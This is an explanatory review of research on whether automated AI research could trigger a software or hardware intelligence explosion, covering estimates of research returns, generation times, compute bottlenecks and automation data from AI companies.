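t* = ∫ dA/f(A)

If the sum is finite, there is a singularity. Otherwise, A is finite at every date, even if its growth rate keeps rising.

Ord's example of the second case is dA/dt = A log A. The growth rate is log A, which rises forever as A rises, so growth is superexponential. But the logarithm rises so slowly that the doubling times add up to infinity. The number of doublings so far grows exponentially. If A starts at 2 and this number doubles every year, A is 4 after one year, 16 after two, 256 after three and 65,536 after four. The doubling times in the opening section's table (8, 4, 2.7, 2 ... years) behave in almost the same way.

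Such an equation could hold if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rises with the logarithm of that number, perhaps because they learn a little from each other's work. Ord admits that only a narrow range of functions lies between exponential growth and a singularity. If ideas get even slightly harder to find, growth could fall outside this range. He gives more weight to a different obstacle, the time each round of improvement takes.

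### The time each cycle takes

Equations like Jones's treat improvement as continuous, so every gain in efficiency immediately helps produce the next. Real AI systems improve in steps. Researchers have to find a better method, build it into a new system and put that system to work. Ord calls the time each step takes the "generation time".

If the generation time never falls below some minimum, a singularity is impossible because only a finite number of cycles fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount. A fixed delay removed the singularity from the speed explosion in the previous section for the same reason. Ord's result is more general because it holds no matter how much each cycle adds.

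He proves that a singularity requires cycle times to shrink so quickly that infinitely many cycles fit into a finite period, and total improvement to grow without limit. If the nth cycle takes 1/n years (one year, then half a year, then a third of a year), the total time is infinite and there is no singularity. If it takes 1/n^1.01 years instead, infinitely many cycles fit into about 101 years.

Ord uses two series to show how little the size of each improvement matters for a singularity. In the first, each cycle multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the nth cycle adds only 1/n to A, yet only this series has a singularity.

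These examples also show that a singularity is a poor guide to speed. In the first case, which has no singularity, A starts at 1 and reaches a 620-digit number after four cycles, which take just over two years. In the second case, which has a singularity, A has risen by only about 69 after 50 years.

If dA/dt = A² and A starts at 1, with time in months, A reaches infinity after one month. If each improvement instead takes a full month to come into use, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after five months. Growth is still superexponential, but A no longer reaches infinity in finite time.

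Chan and colleagues report that large training runs can take three months or more, which slows each cycle of improvement. Developers can avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training, and more efficient training would shorten the runs. It is unclear how much time either approach could save. Ord notes that some cycles are much shorter, since an AI system can redesign the software around a model in seconds. But that software is only a small part of what makes AI systems good at research, so he expects these gains to run out quickly unless the model improves too. At the other extreme, developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

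For these reasons, Ord thinks an explosion could go through several phases. Progress starts at the exponential rate set by human researchers. As AI takes over, cycles get shorter and growth becomes superexponential. Once the cycles can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again but much faster. Eventually it slows as the system approaches some limit.

Suppose each cycle improves efficiency by 50%. The first cycle takes six months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. Efficiency initially grows about 2.25-fold a year. After 17 cycles, which take just over four years, efficiency is nearly 1,000 times as high and grows 130-fold a year. Growth then continues at that rate without accelerating, because the cycles can't get any shorter.

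### What measurements could show

If monthly growth rises from 10% to 20% to 30%, growth is superexponential, but that does not necessarily lead to a singularity. If the rate keeps rising in equal steps, A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date. Whether there is a singularity depends on what happens at every future level of A, so no measurement over a limited range can settle the question. Cunningham and colleagues likewise warn that acceleration at one moment need not last, because the elasticities can change. Ord treats measured acceleration as real but limited evidence, and suggests that companies also report their generation times.

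The choice of scale matters too, since progress can be superexponential in A but not in log A. A singularity is harder to remove by changing the scale, because if A becomes infinite, log A does as well. But some scales can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Ord's example is the average time between failures, which becomes infinite when a system's success rate on a particular kind of task reaches 100%. An infinite METR time horizon would similarly mean perfect reliability on tasks like those METR uses, but the system might still lack abilities that those tasks don't test.

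Ord also warns that long-run behaviour is extremely sensitive to small differences near the threshold, while measurements of AI progress are rough. This makes it very hard to predict whether growth will eventually fade, but matters much less for predicting the next decade. With fixed compute, λ at 0.6 and a first doubling that takes a year, efficiency grows about 1,000-fold in 11.1 years if r is 0.95 and in 9.2 years if r is 1.05. Growth gradually fades in the first case, while in the second the equation gives infinite efficiency after 51 years.

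## Estimates of whether AI research has reached the threshold

With compute fixed and AI doing all the research, the equations predict acceleration if r is above 1. Several researchers have estimated r from past progress in AI and other software. Others have examined whether today's AI systems, which do only part of the research, already speed it up enough to start a self-sustaining acceleration.

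### Estimating r from past progress

The usual way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles every 9 months and research effort every 12, r is 12/9, or about 1.33. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, explain that this ratio equals λ/β once both quantities are growing at steady rates. If research effort has only recently begun to grow faster, efficiency is still catching up and the ratio understates r. Leading AI companies have expanded their staff rapidly since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so estimates from recent data may be too low.

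Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its frequent updates between 2013 and 2024 provide a detailed record of how much less computing power it needed to play equally well. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, relied on Epoch AI's analysis of image recognition, which measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, counted published papers in three fields of AI. For their simulations, Davidson and Houlden used a range of values from 0.4 to 3.6, with probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

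| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | above 1 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

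Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but only the range for language models lies entirely above 1, and only slightly. Under Davidson and Houlden's assumption, the probability that r exceeds 1 is about 58%. Eth and Davidson also cite estimates of 1.1 for programs that solve linear optimisation problems and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Since r varies this much between kinds of software, an estimate for chess or image recognition is weak evidence about r for language models.

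The AI estimates also measure how efficiently developers can train a model, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on how efficiently they can run one. According to Chan and colleagues, nobody knows whether research yields similar returns for training and running models. Compute also grew quickly during the years the estimates cover, so they may overstate researchers' contribution by including progress that required more chips.

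### What counts as research effort

Counting papers in one field misses useful work in others. For example, many language models use residual connections, shortcuts that let information skip layers of a network. This idea draws heavily on work on image recognition. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and its spending on compute since late 2022. They gave compute a weight of two thirds, its approximate share of research spending.

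The table shows how much the choice matters if efficiency triples each year. The figure for the whole sector comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

| Measure of research effort | Annual growth of effort | r |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's staff and compute | 3.2-fold | 0.95 |
| OpenAI's staff alone | 2.3-fold | 1.3 |
| Research and engineering staff across the AI sector | 1.23-fold | 5.3 |

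None of these measures is clearly right. OpenAI uses ideas from universities and other companies, and university research probably grows more slowly than OpenAI's own, so including it would raise r. But many ideas from outside the leading companies may not work on the largest models, so counting them could overstate their contribution.

Researchers can't easily determine from data which measure of research effort to use. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure fits the record of progress significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference. Because research effort obviously does make a difference, this result shows how poorly the data distinguish between measures. The record of progress in AI is also sparse. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of efficiency growth for each field and had to assume that it was constant.

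Even a perfect estimate of r from past data could mislead, because economists developed Jones's equation for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year. An intelligence explosion would multiply research effort many times within a few years. Ho and Whitfill point out that the equation sets no limit on how much research people or machines can do in parallel, so it implies that an unlimited number of researchers would make unlimited progress in five minutes, even though they would really have to wait for experiments to finish.

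### Cheaper AI labour and a wider range of tasks

A single value of r also doesn't distinguish between AI that does the same research tasks more efficiently and AI that can do more of them. Karthik Tadepalli estimates the two separately in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Greater efficiency alone is eventually limited by the tasks that only humans can do. Expanding the range of tasks AI can do isn't enough on its own either. If a fixed stock of chips runs a fixed number of AI researchers, learning new tasks leaves fewer researchers for each task, and a workforce that never grows can't keep up as ideas get harder to find.

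For the first condition, Tadepalli estimates that the efficiency of running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at leading companies grows about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the growth rates gives efficiency returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

The second condition depends on how quickly AI takes over research tasks. Companies don't publish detailed enough data to measure this directly, so Tadepalli infers it from METR's time horizons in three steps:

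1. Assume that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer.
2. Use 96 METR tasks that people have completed to estimate how working hours divide between short and long tasks. Beyond four hours, the share of hours that belongs to tasks longer than T falls in proportion to T^(−1.31).
3. Combine the two. Each doubling of the time horizon divides the share of work left to people by 2^1.31, or about 2.5, so AI takes over roughly 60% of what remained.

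If people do 40% of the work, for example, one doubling of the horizon reduces their share to 16% and a second to about 6.5%. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli credits software with 46% of that growth and counts only that part, because a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without more compute. Better software alone would double the horizon about every 285 days and cut people's share of the work by a factor of 3.2 each year.

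With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.61, each doubling of cumulative research causes an approximately 11-fold increase in the ceiling that human tasks place on research. That is 3.45 doublings of the ceiling, so the capability returns are 3.45, far above the threshold of 1.

The calculation uses only the growth rate of the time horizon, which has been the same at 80% reliability as at 50%. Using the 50% horizon is therefore a smaller problem than it may seem, even though a model with a 50% chance of completing a task arguably hasn't automated it. A more serious problem is that the first step measures a task's difficulty only by its length. If some short tasks require judgement that AI lacks, a longer time horizon won't be enough to automate them.

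The estimate of 1.31 is also based on only 15 tasks longer than four hours. Including all tasks longer than one hour lowers it to 0.52, which would reduce the capability returns to about 1.4. The returns would fall by a similar amount if research tasks couldn't substitute for each other at all. Either change alone leaves the condition met, but both together reduce the returns to about 0.5. Nobody has measured the elasticity of substitution between AI research tasks. The nearest evidence comes from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), whose two models gave very different estimates of how easily research compute and staff replace each other.

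Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. The efficiency condition held in 56% of them, the capability condition in 85%, and both in 49%.

The 49% is the share of simulations that met both conditions, given ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. It isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion. The model also leaves out experimental compute, which could make an explosion less likely, and AI with better research judgement than any person, which could make one more likely.

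The result is especially sensitive to the estimate of how fast AI gets cheaper to run. Tadepalli averaged four estimates and gave half the weight to one from a study of falling prices for AI models, which found that efficiency grew 3.2-fold a year. That estimate alone would give efficiency returns of about 1.36. Another estimate, based only on improvements that help models of every size, was growth of about 9% a year, which would give returns of only 0.1. If the central estimate came from the price study alone, with the same spread around it, the efficiency condition would hold in about three quarters of simulations instead of 56%.

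The two conditions never held together in the 20% of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but they did 85% of the time in the 20% with the fastest. Better data on efficiency growth would therefore do more to settle the question than better data on all the other inputs combined.

### Research gains per point of capability

Tadepalli's calculation concerns how the feedback loop would behave in the long run. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether it is already strong enough. They multiply three quantities, and the loop sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1:

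(returns to research) × (rise in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of efficiency growth) > 1

This estimate uses a value of 1 for the returns to research, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Increasing efficiency by a factor of e (one unit of growth) adds about 6.5 ECI points if better algorithms help as much as more compute. To reach the threshold, the middle term must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

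Suppose a new model increases research effort by 15%. Efficiency eventually rises by about 15% too, which adds roughly one ECI point. If that point increases research effort by another 15%, the cycle can repeat with gains of the same size.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual productivity gain per ECI point by comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher. In April 2026, engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, because 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

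At 9%, each improvement leads to another about 56% as large, and the series adds up to about 2.3 times the original improvement. In this calculation, AI already amplifies progress, but the effect fades unless staff or compute keeps growing.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported 1.4-fold to twofold gains, or about 2–4% per point over the same 16 points. Total research effort also rises less than engineers' productivity, because research needs compute as well as labour. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour productivity raises total effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point.

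Other weaknesses could make 9% too low. The figure is an average over more than a year, and the newest models may add much more per point than earlier ones. If one of the two doublings in the fourfold gain came from the last four points, the recent figure would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. The engineers were also reporting on Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, so 16 points may be the wrong distance.

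The threshold is also uncertain, and the table shows how it changes with different returns to research. The table also includes the smaller gain of 4 to 5 ECI points that Ho and colleagues found when comparing models within the same family.

| Returns to research | Threshold at 6.5 ECI points | Threshold at 4.5 ECI points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.83 (chess) | 19% | 27% |
| 1 (Cunningham and colleagues) | 15% | 22% |
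| 1.26 (image recognition) | 12% | 18% |
| 1.89 (language models) | 8% | 12% |

With the language-model estimate of r and 6.5 points, the threshold is just below 9%, so the reported gains would be large enough to reach it. But most combinations of these two inputs put the threshold well above 9%, and the reported gains are probably exaggerated. The calibration therefore supports the conclusion that AI had not reached the threshold by spring 2026, though it can't show how far away it was.

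Crossing the threshold might also produce only a brief spurt of progress. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each using half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needs any compute, overall efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that a computer can check quickly, such as making code run faster, but some of these gains are limited. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

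### Progress after full automation

Chan and colleagues agree that the gains from AI have not yet reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it. They are more concerned with what happens once AI does all the research. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times as fast within about 1.5 years.

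In the worked example from the opening section, each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. The 76% comes from the averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for the three fields, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, even though some of them will duplicate each other's work. Ho and Whitfill call values of λ above 1 unrealistic. They hope they can still estimate the ratio of λ to β from the data, even though they can't pin down either number.

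The speed of the acceleration depends on both λ and r, so the table repeats the calculation with other values of each. The first doubling of efficiency still takes 4.5 months.

| λ | r = 1.2 | r = 1.4 | r = 1.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 | 27 months | 17 months | 11 months |
| 1 | 37 months | 23 months | 14 months |
| 0.5 | 72 months | 43 months | 27 months |

Even if r is between 1.2 and 1.9, a tenfold speed-up could take anywhere from one year to six. A lower λ also means efficiency has to improve much more before progress is ten times as fast. With r at 1.4, the required improvement is about 300-fold if λ is 1.4, but about ten-million-fold if λ is 0.5. Davidson and Houlden assume that efficiency can rise between a million-fold and 10¹⁶-fold after full automation before it reaches its limits. Ten-million-fold is near the bottom of that range, so efficiency could reach its limits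 before progress became ten times as fast.

The calculation is conservative in one respect, because it starts from today's pace of software progress, while fully automated research might begin with a far larger workforce than today's. A sudden increase in researchers would shorten the first doublings, even if r were below 1.

### How much of the research AI already does

These calculations apply only when AI can do all the research. Anthropic's internal data give some idea of how close that is. The company divided its work on developing models into 378 types of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. Chan and colleagues report that the share of this work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

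The increase is very rapid, but its direct effect on speed is still modest. If the automated work used to take 26% of staff time and now takes none, the same staff can do about 1.35 times as much. A fourfold gain would require AI to save 75% of their time. When Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in April, AI was completing little of the work by itself, so most of any real gain must have come from AI helping with tasks that people still directed.

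The change looks much bigger when measured by code. AI's share of the code that Anthropic approved rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Cunningham and colleagues note that the number of lines each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But research doesn't advance in proportion to lines of code, because people also have to choose experiments, wait for results and interpret them.

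How companies use their chips is more informative, because running AI programmers leaves less compute for experiments. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The company evidently finds this work valuable, but without knowing the starting share, we can't tell how much of its research now depends on AI.

Self-reported gains need particular caution. In early 2025, METR had experienced developers complete 246 real programming tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, and found that AI made them less productive. The models have improved greatly since then, but METR considers its larger follow-up study unreliable, partly because developers were selective about which tasks they submitted. So there is still no good controlled measurement of how much current models speed up research.

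AI's abilities remain uneven. Leading models outperform people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems with a clear score, but they solve few complex debugging problems. Research judgement, which many people expect to be harder to automate, is improving. When Anthropic compared choices about what to do next in AI research, Claude Mythos Preview's were better than human researchers' 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

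Chan and colleagues extrapolate METR's recent trend and find that AI could complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. Their co-author Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, gave a 60% chance in May 2026 that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. Clark's forecast reflects newer evidence, but it also concerns a different event. An AI system that can build its successor would sustain accelerating progress only if r is above 1.

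## Whether software progress needs growing compute

When r is above 1, progress accelerates only if adding AI researchers is enough on its own to speed up research. But researchers need compute to test their ideas, and some algorithmic improvements help mainly in very large training runs. If a fixed stock of chips limits research in either way, growing compute could be necessary for an intelligence explosion, though it might not be sufficient.

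### More researchers with the same chips

The earlier formula for machines and workers can also describe AI research. Research effort is then (½Eᵖ + ½Lᵖ)^(1/p), where E is experimental compute, L is the number of researchers and p is again 1 − 1/σ. If E and L both start at 1, research effort also starts at 1. The table shows how much it rises from there if AI multiplies the number of researchers while experimental compute stays fixed.

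| σ | 1,000 times as many researchers | A million times as many | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 5/7 (about 0.71) | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 5/6 (about 0.83) | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2.58 | 330 | 320,000 | none |

Studies of other industries put σ between about 0.45 and 0.87, according to Tom Davidson's essay *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025). One estimate for US manufacturing is 0.7, and if AI research were similar, even a million times as many researchers would speed up progress less than sixfold.

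The table gives compute and researchers equal weight, as Davidson does. If compute instead gets two thirds of the weight, as in Ho and Whitfill, the ceiling falls from 5.7 to 2.8 when σ is 5/7, and from 32 to 7.6 when σ is 5/6.

Whitfill and Wu derive the conditions for a software intelligence explosion. If σ is above 1, r still has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by the researchers' weight has to exceed 1. With a weight of one third, r would have to be above 3, which is higher than most estimates. If σ is below 1, research effort approaches its ceiling and progress eventually slows, unless ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider easier ideas implausible, because human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI's help.

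In practice, companies keep adding compute. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on it in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Extra compute is very useful when AI researchers are plentiful. If σ is 5/7 and a company already has 1,000 times its original number of researchers, tripling its experimental compute raises research effort from 4.9 to 13.4 times the original level.

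But steady growth in compute would not make progress accelerate for long. When σ is below 1 and AI researchers are abundant, research effort grows only as fast as experimental compute, and efficiency eventually grows r times as fast as compute. If r is 1 and compute grows 2.5-fold a year, efficiency also grows 2.5-fold a year, which is slower than its recent threefold yearly growth. A sudden increase in AI researchers would speed up progress temporarily, and growing compute would then sustain progress at a steady rate.

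### What companies' spending shows

Leading companies use most of their research compute for work other than training the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only about a tenth went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, basic research, synthetic data and unreleased models.

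The $5 billion total comes from press reports, while the cost of the training runs is Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch assumed that GPT-4.5 used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying these figures gives a cost of $130 million to $1.2 billion, and even the high end is less than a quarter of the total.

As at OpenAI, final training runs took a minority of research compute spending at two Chinese AI companies. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found shares of about 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. These are shares of money, and the final runs' shares of arithmetic operations would be higher if experiments use chips less efficiently, as they probably do.

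Such spending shows that companies find experiments valuable, but it doesn't reveal σ. A company's spending shares indicate how much it would gain from slightly more of each input, but not what would happen if one grew a thousandfold while the other stayed fixed.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how companies respond to prices. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute gets cheaper relative to researchers' wages, a company buys more compute per researcher, and σ measures how strongly it responds. If the price of compute falls tenfold relative to wages, compute per researcher rises about threefold when σ is 0.5 and about 380-fold when σ is 2.58.

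Whitfill and Wu first estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, at 2.58, which would make the two very good substitutes. But a useful experiment may have to be a certain fraction of the size of the largest models, and so need more compute as those models grow. When Whitfill and Wu replaced total research compute with the number of such experiments a company could run, their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without running more large experiments brings no extra progress.

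The contrast between the two estimates is more informative than either number. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. This implies that the number of large experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio can change. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, while GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's.

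The estimate of 2.58 is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, it fell to 0.89, below the threshold.

### Algorithms that work best at large scale

Compute could limit software progress even if researchers could run all the experiments they wanted, because some algorithms help little unless training runs are large. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without well-known innovations and found that, combined, the ones they tested made training only about eight times as efficient.

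Much of the missing progress seems to appear only at large scale. The researchers compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the kind of network it replaced. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy at predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 3,400-fold, extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023. They attribute 88% of it, measured in doublings, to two changes that help more as compute grows: the switch to Transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data.

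The extrapolation is long, since the largest Transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The experiments also left out improvements in training data, and the study covers only the period before reasoning models. But the finding matters for any forecast based on past efficiency growth, because measured efficiency can rise without new ideas. If a company trains the same kind of Transformer with more compute each year, the Transformer's efficiency advantage over an LSTM keeps growing even though the algorithm hasn't improved.

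Cunningham and colleagues summarise the results as showing that efficiency grows about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the scale of leading models. If research effort triples every year, these rates imply r values of 0.37 and 0.83. The lower figure is probably too pessimistic for a leading company, which could still do large training runs with a fixed stock of chips.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe an extreme case. Researchers usually assume that capability depends on A × T, where T is training compute. The alternative is

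capability = min(A, T) × T

Here, improving algorithms (A) beyond the level of training compute (T) has no effect until training compute catches up. Suppose T stays at 100 while A rises from 10 to 100 and then to 1,000. Capability rises from 1,000 to 10,000 and stays there, whereas A × T would reach 100,000. If T then doubles, capability quadruples, because doubling T also doubles the usable level of A.

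Growing compute is necessary for lasting progress in this case, but it doesn't produce an explosion. Once algorithms are ahead of compute, capability equals T², the square of training compute. If training compute grows 2.7-fold a year, capability grows only exponentially, by about 7.3-fold a year, however fast algorithms improve.

This limit may be weaker than past progress suggests. Companies expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for algorithms that could exploit it. With a fixed stock of chips, AI researchers might look for ways to get more out of smaller runs, as university laboratories already do. Cunningham and colleagues think rapid self-improvement may still be possible this way. But universities have had this incentive for years, so the modest gains at small scale are some evidence that algorithms that improve smaller runs are hard to find.

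### Ways around the bottleneck

Davidson thinks a shortage of compute is unlikely to stop a software intelligence explosion in its early stages. Estimates of σ from other industries typically compare cases where the ratio of workers to equipment differs about twofold, so they are a poor guide to a thousandfold change. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as their company's best. That speedup alone would exceed the ceiling of 5.7 for a σ of 5/7.

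Davidson considers a ceiling below ten implausible and a ceiling below 30 somewhat implausible, so he expects σ to be between 5/6 and 1. He is judging what brilliant researchers could do with today's chips, based partly on conversations with AI researchers. Someone who thinks experiments are indispensable can accept a low ceiling.

His argument about how much compute experiments need is stronger. Better algorithms have historically made experiments more efficient, as Forethought noted in its earlier report. If doubling A halves the compute needed for each experiment and each AI researcher, the same chips support twice as many of both. Research effort then doubles whatever σ is, and the condition for acceleration is again that r exceeds 1. But if the compute needed per experiment falls more slowly than the compute needed per AI researcher, experiments can still limit progress when σ is below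 1.

This argument also fails if experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to learn enough from much smaller experiments. He adds that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could a decade ago. Algorithms have kept improving anyway.

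A commenter in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, the LessWrong discussion of Davidson's essay, points out that individual companies may not have cut back on large experiments. Suppose a company spends half as much compute on experiments as on its main training run. It can run 500 experiments, each a thousandth the size of the main run, whether that main run costs $1 million or $100 million. Steady progress is therefore weak evidence that researchers can manage with fewer large experiments.

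Another commenter argues from history that σ can't be low. In the 13 years after AlexNet, the compute available for experiments grew about 100 million-fold, while research labour grew perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If σ were low, researchers would have become the scarce input and the share of company budgets spent on compute would have shrunk, but it did not.

Companies would have bought more compute anyway as it became much cheaper relative to researchers, but falling prices don't fully explain why compute per researcher rose at least 10,000-fold. Even if compute had become 1,000 times as cheap relative to wages, an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 5/7 between compute and researchers would account for only a 140-fold rise.

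Davidson accepts this objection to a low σ for raw compute, but considers it weaker if experiments must grow with the largest models, because companies then had to buy far more compute just to run the same number of useful experiments. The disagreement therefore depends on this assumption about experiment size, which is the one that reversed Whitfill and Wu's result. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance of a very large software intelligence explosion, in which effective training compute rises 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

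Plentiful compute might not be enough for an intelligence explosion either. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, notes that more chips don't shorten experiments whose steps must happen in order. And if the number of AI researchers grows faster than the tools for coordinating them improve, an explosion could be slower or not happen at all.

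Cunningham and colleagues report early evidence of such a limit. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but nearly stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. This budget covered the agents and their experiments, so a shortage of compute doesn't explain why they stalled. The evidence comes from a single run, and better agents might get further.

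### Separating the effects of researchers and compute

Historical data can't settle how much compute matters to software progress, because researchers and compute have grown at the same time. Suppose a company's staff grows 2.3-fold a year, its compute grows fourfold and its algorithmic efficiency triples. The efficiency gains could come entirely from researchers, with each doubling of staff leading to 1.3 doublings of efficiency, or entirely from compute, with each doubling of compute leading to 0.8 doublings of efficiency, and the data would fit both explanations equally well.

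When AI automates research on a fixed stock of chips, software progress accelerates if it depends only on researchers, because better algorithms let the same chips run more of them. If progress depends only on compute, it slows as ideas get harder to find, however many AI researchers a company runs.

An AI company could test whether software progress needs growing compute by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive, and suggest using AI agents in place of people. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

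The theories predict such similar effects from doubling the number of researchers that managers could not estimate the effect precisely enough to distinguish them. With equal weights, doubling raises research effort 1.33-fold if σ is 0.5, 1.41-fold if σ is 1 and 1.47-fold if σ is 2.58. With 100 times as many researchers, the increases are 2-fold, 10-fold and 35-fold. A company could realistically make such a large change only with AI agents.

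The company would also have to try each team's best methods in a much larger training run. If methods found with little compute still work there, small experiments can replace large ones, but if they often fail, researchers will need more compute as models grow.

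## Feedback through chip design, chip production and investment

In the calculations so far, compute was either fixed or growing at a steady rate. But AI could speed up that growth by designing better chips, building more of them or earning the money to buy them. Because those chips would in turn run more AI, compute could grow superexponentially, and an intelligence explosion would no longer depend on software alone.

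*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, a Forethought research note by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), describes two feedback loops in hardware. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research and design work at companies such as Nvidia (which designs AI chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which makes the machines that print their circuits). In the chip production loop, AI and robots build the factories and the chips. A third loop works through investment, as AI raises output and the higher output funds more research and more chips.

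### How long each loop takes

Better hardware takes longer to put to use than better software, and the delay depends on what AI improves. A better chip design that existing factories can make needs only a production run, while a new way of making chips may need new machines and a new factory.

Rapid growth in the world's stock of AI chips shortens one part of the delay, the time better chips take to replace old ones. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, 60% of it is always less than a year old, so an improved design makes up most of the stock within a year of going into mass production.

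Ord describes Hans Moravec's calculation of how quickly chips must improve to produce a singularity, if faster chips also speed up their designers. Suppose the first generation takes two years to design. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, the design times are 2, 1/2, 2/9, 1/8 ... years, and there is a singularity because infinitely many generations fit into about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the design times are 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 ... years, which add up to infinity, so there is no singularity. Computers still get faster exponentially in the second case, by about 65% a year, even though each generation adds only a fixed amount of speed. A fixed manufacturing delay for each generation would prevent the singularity in the first case too.

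The investment loop could start before AI designs or builds anything. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a hypothetical chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and earns $20 or even $200 an hour doing the work of a human knowledge worker. If the $2 includes the cost of buying the chip, $20 an hour would pay for that chip and nine more.

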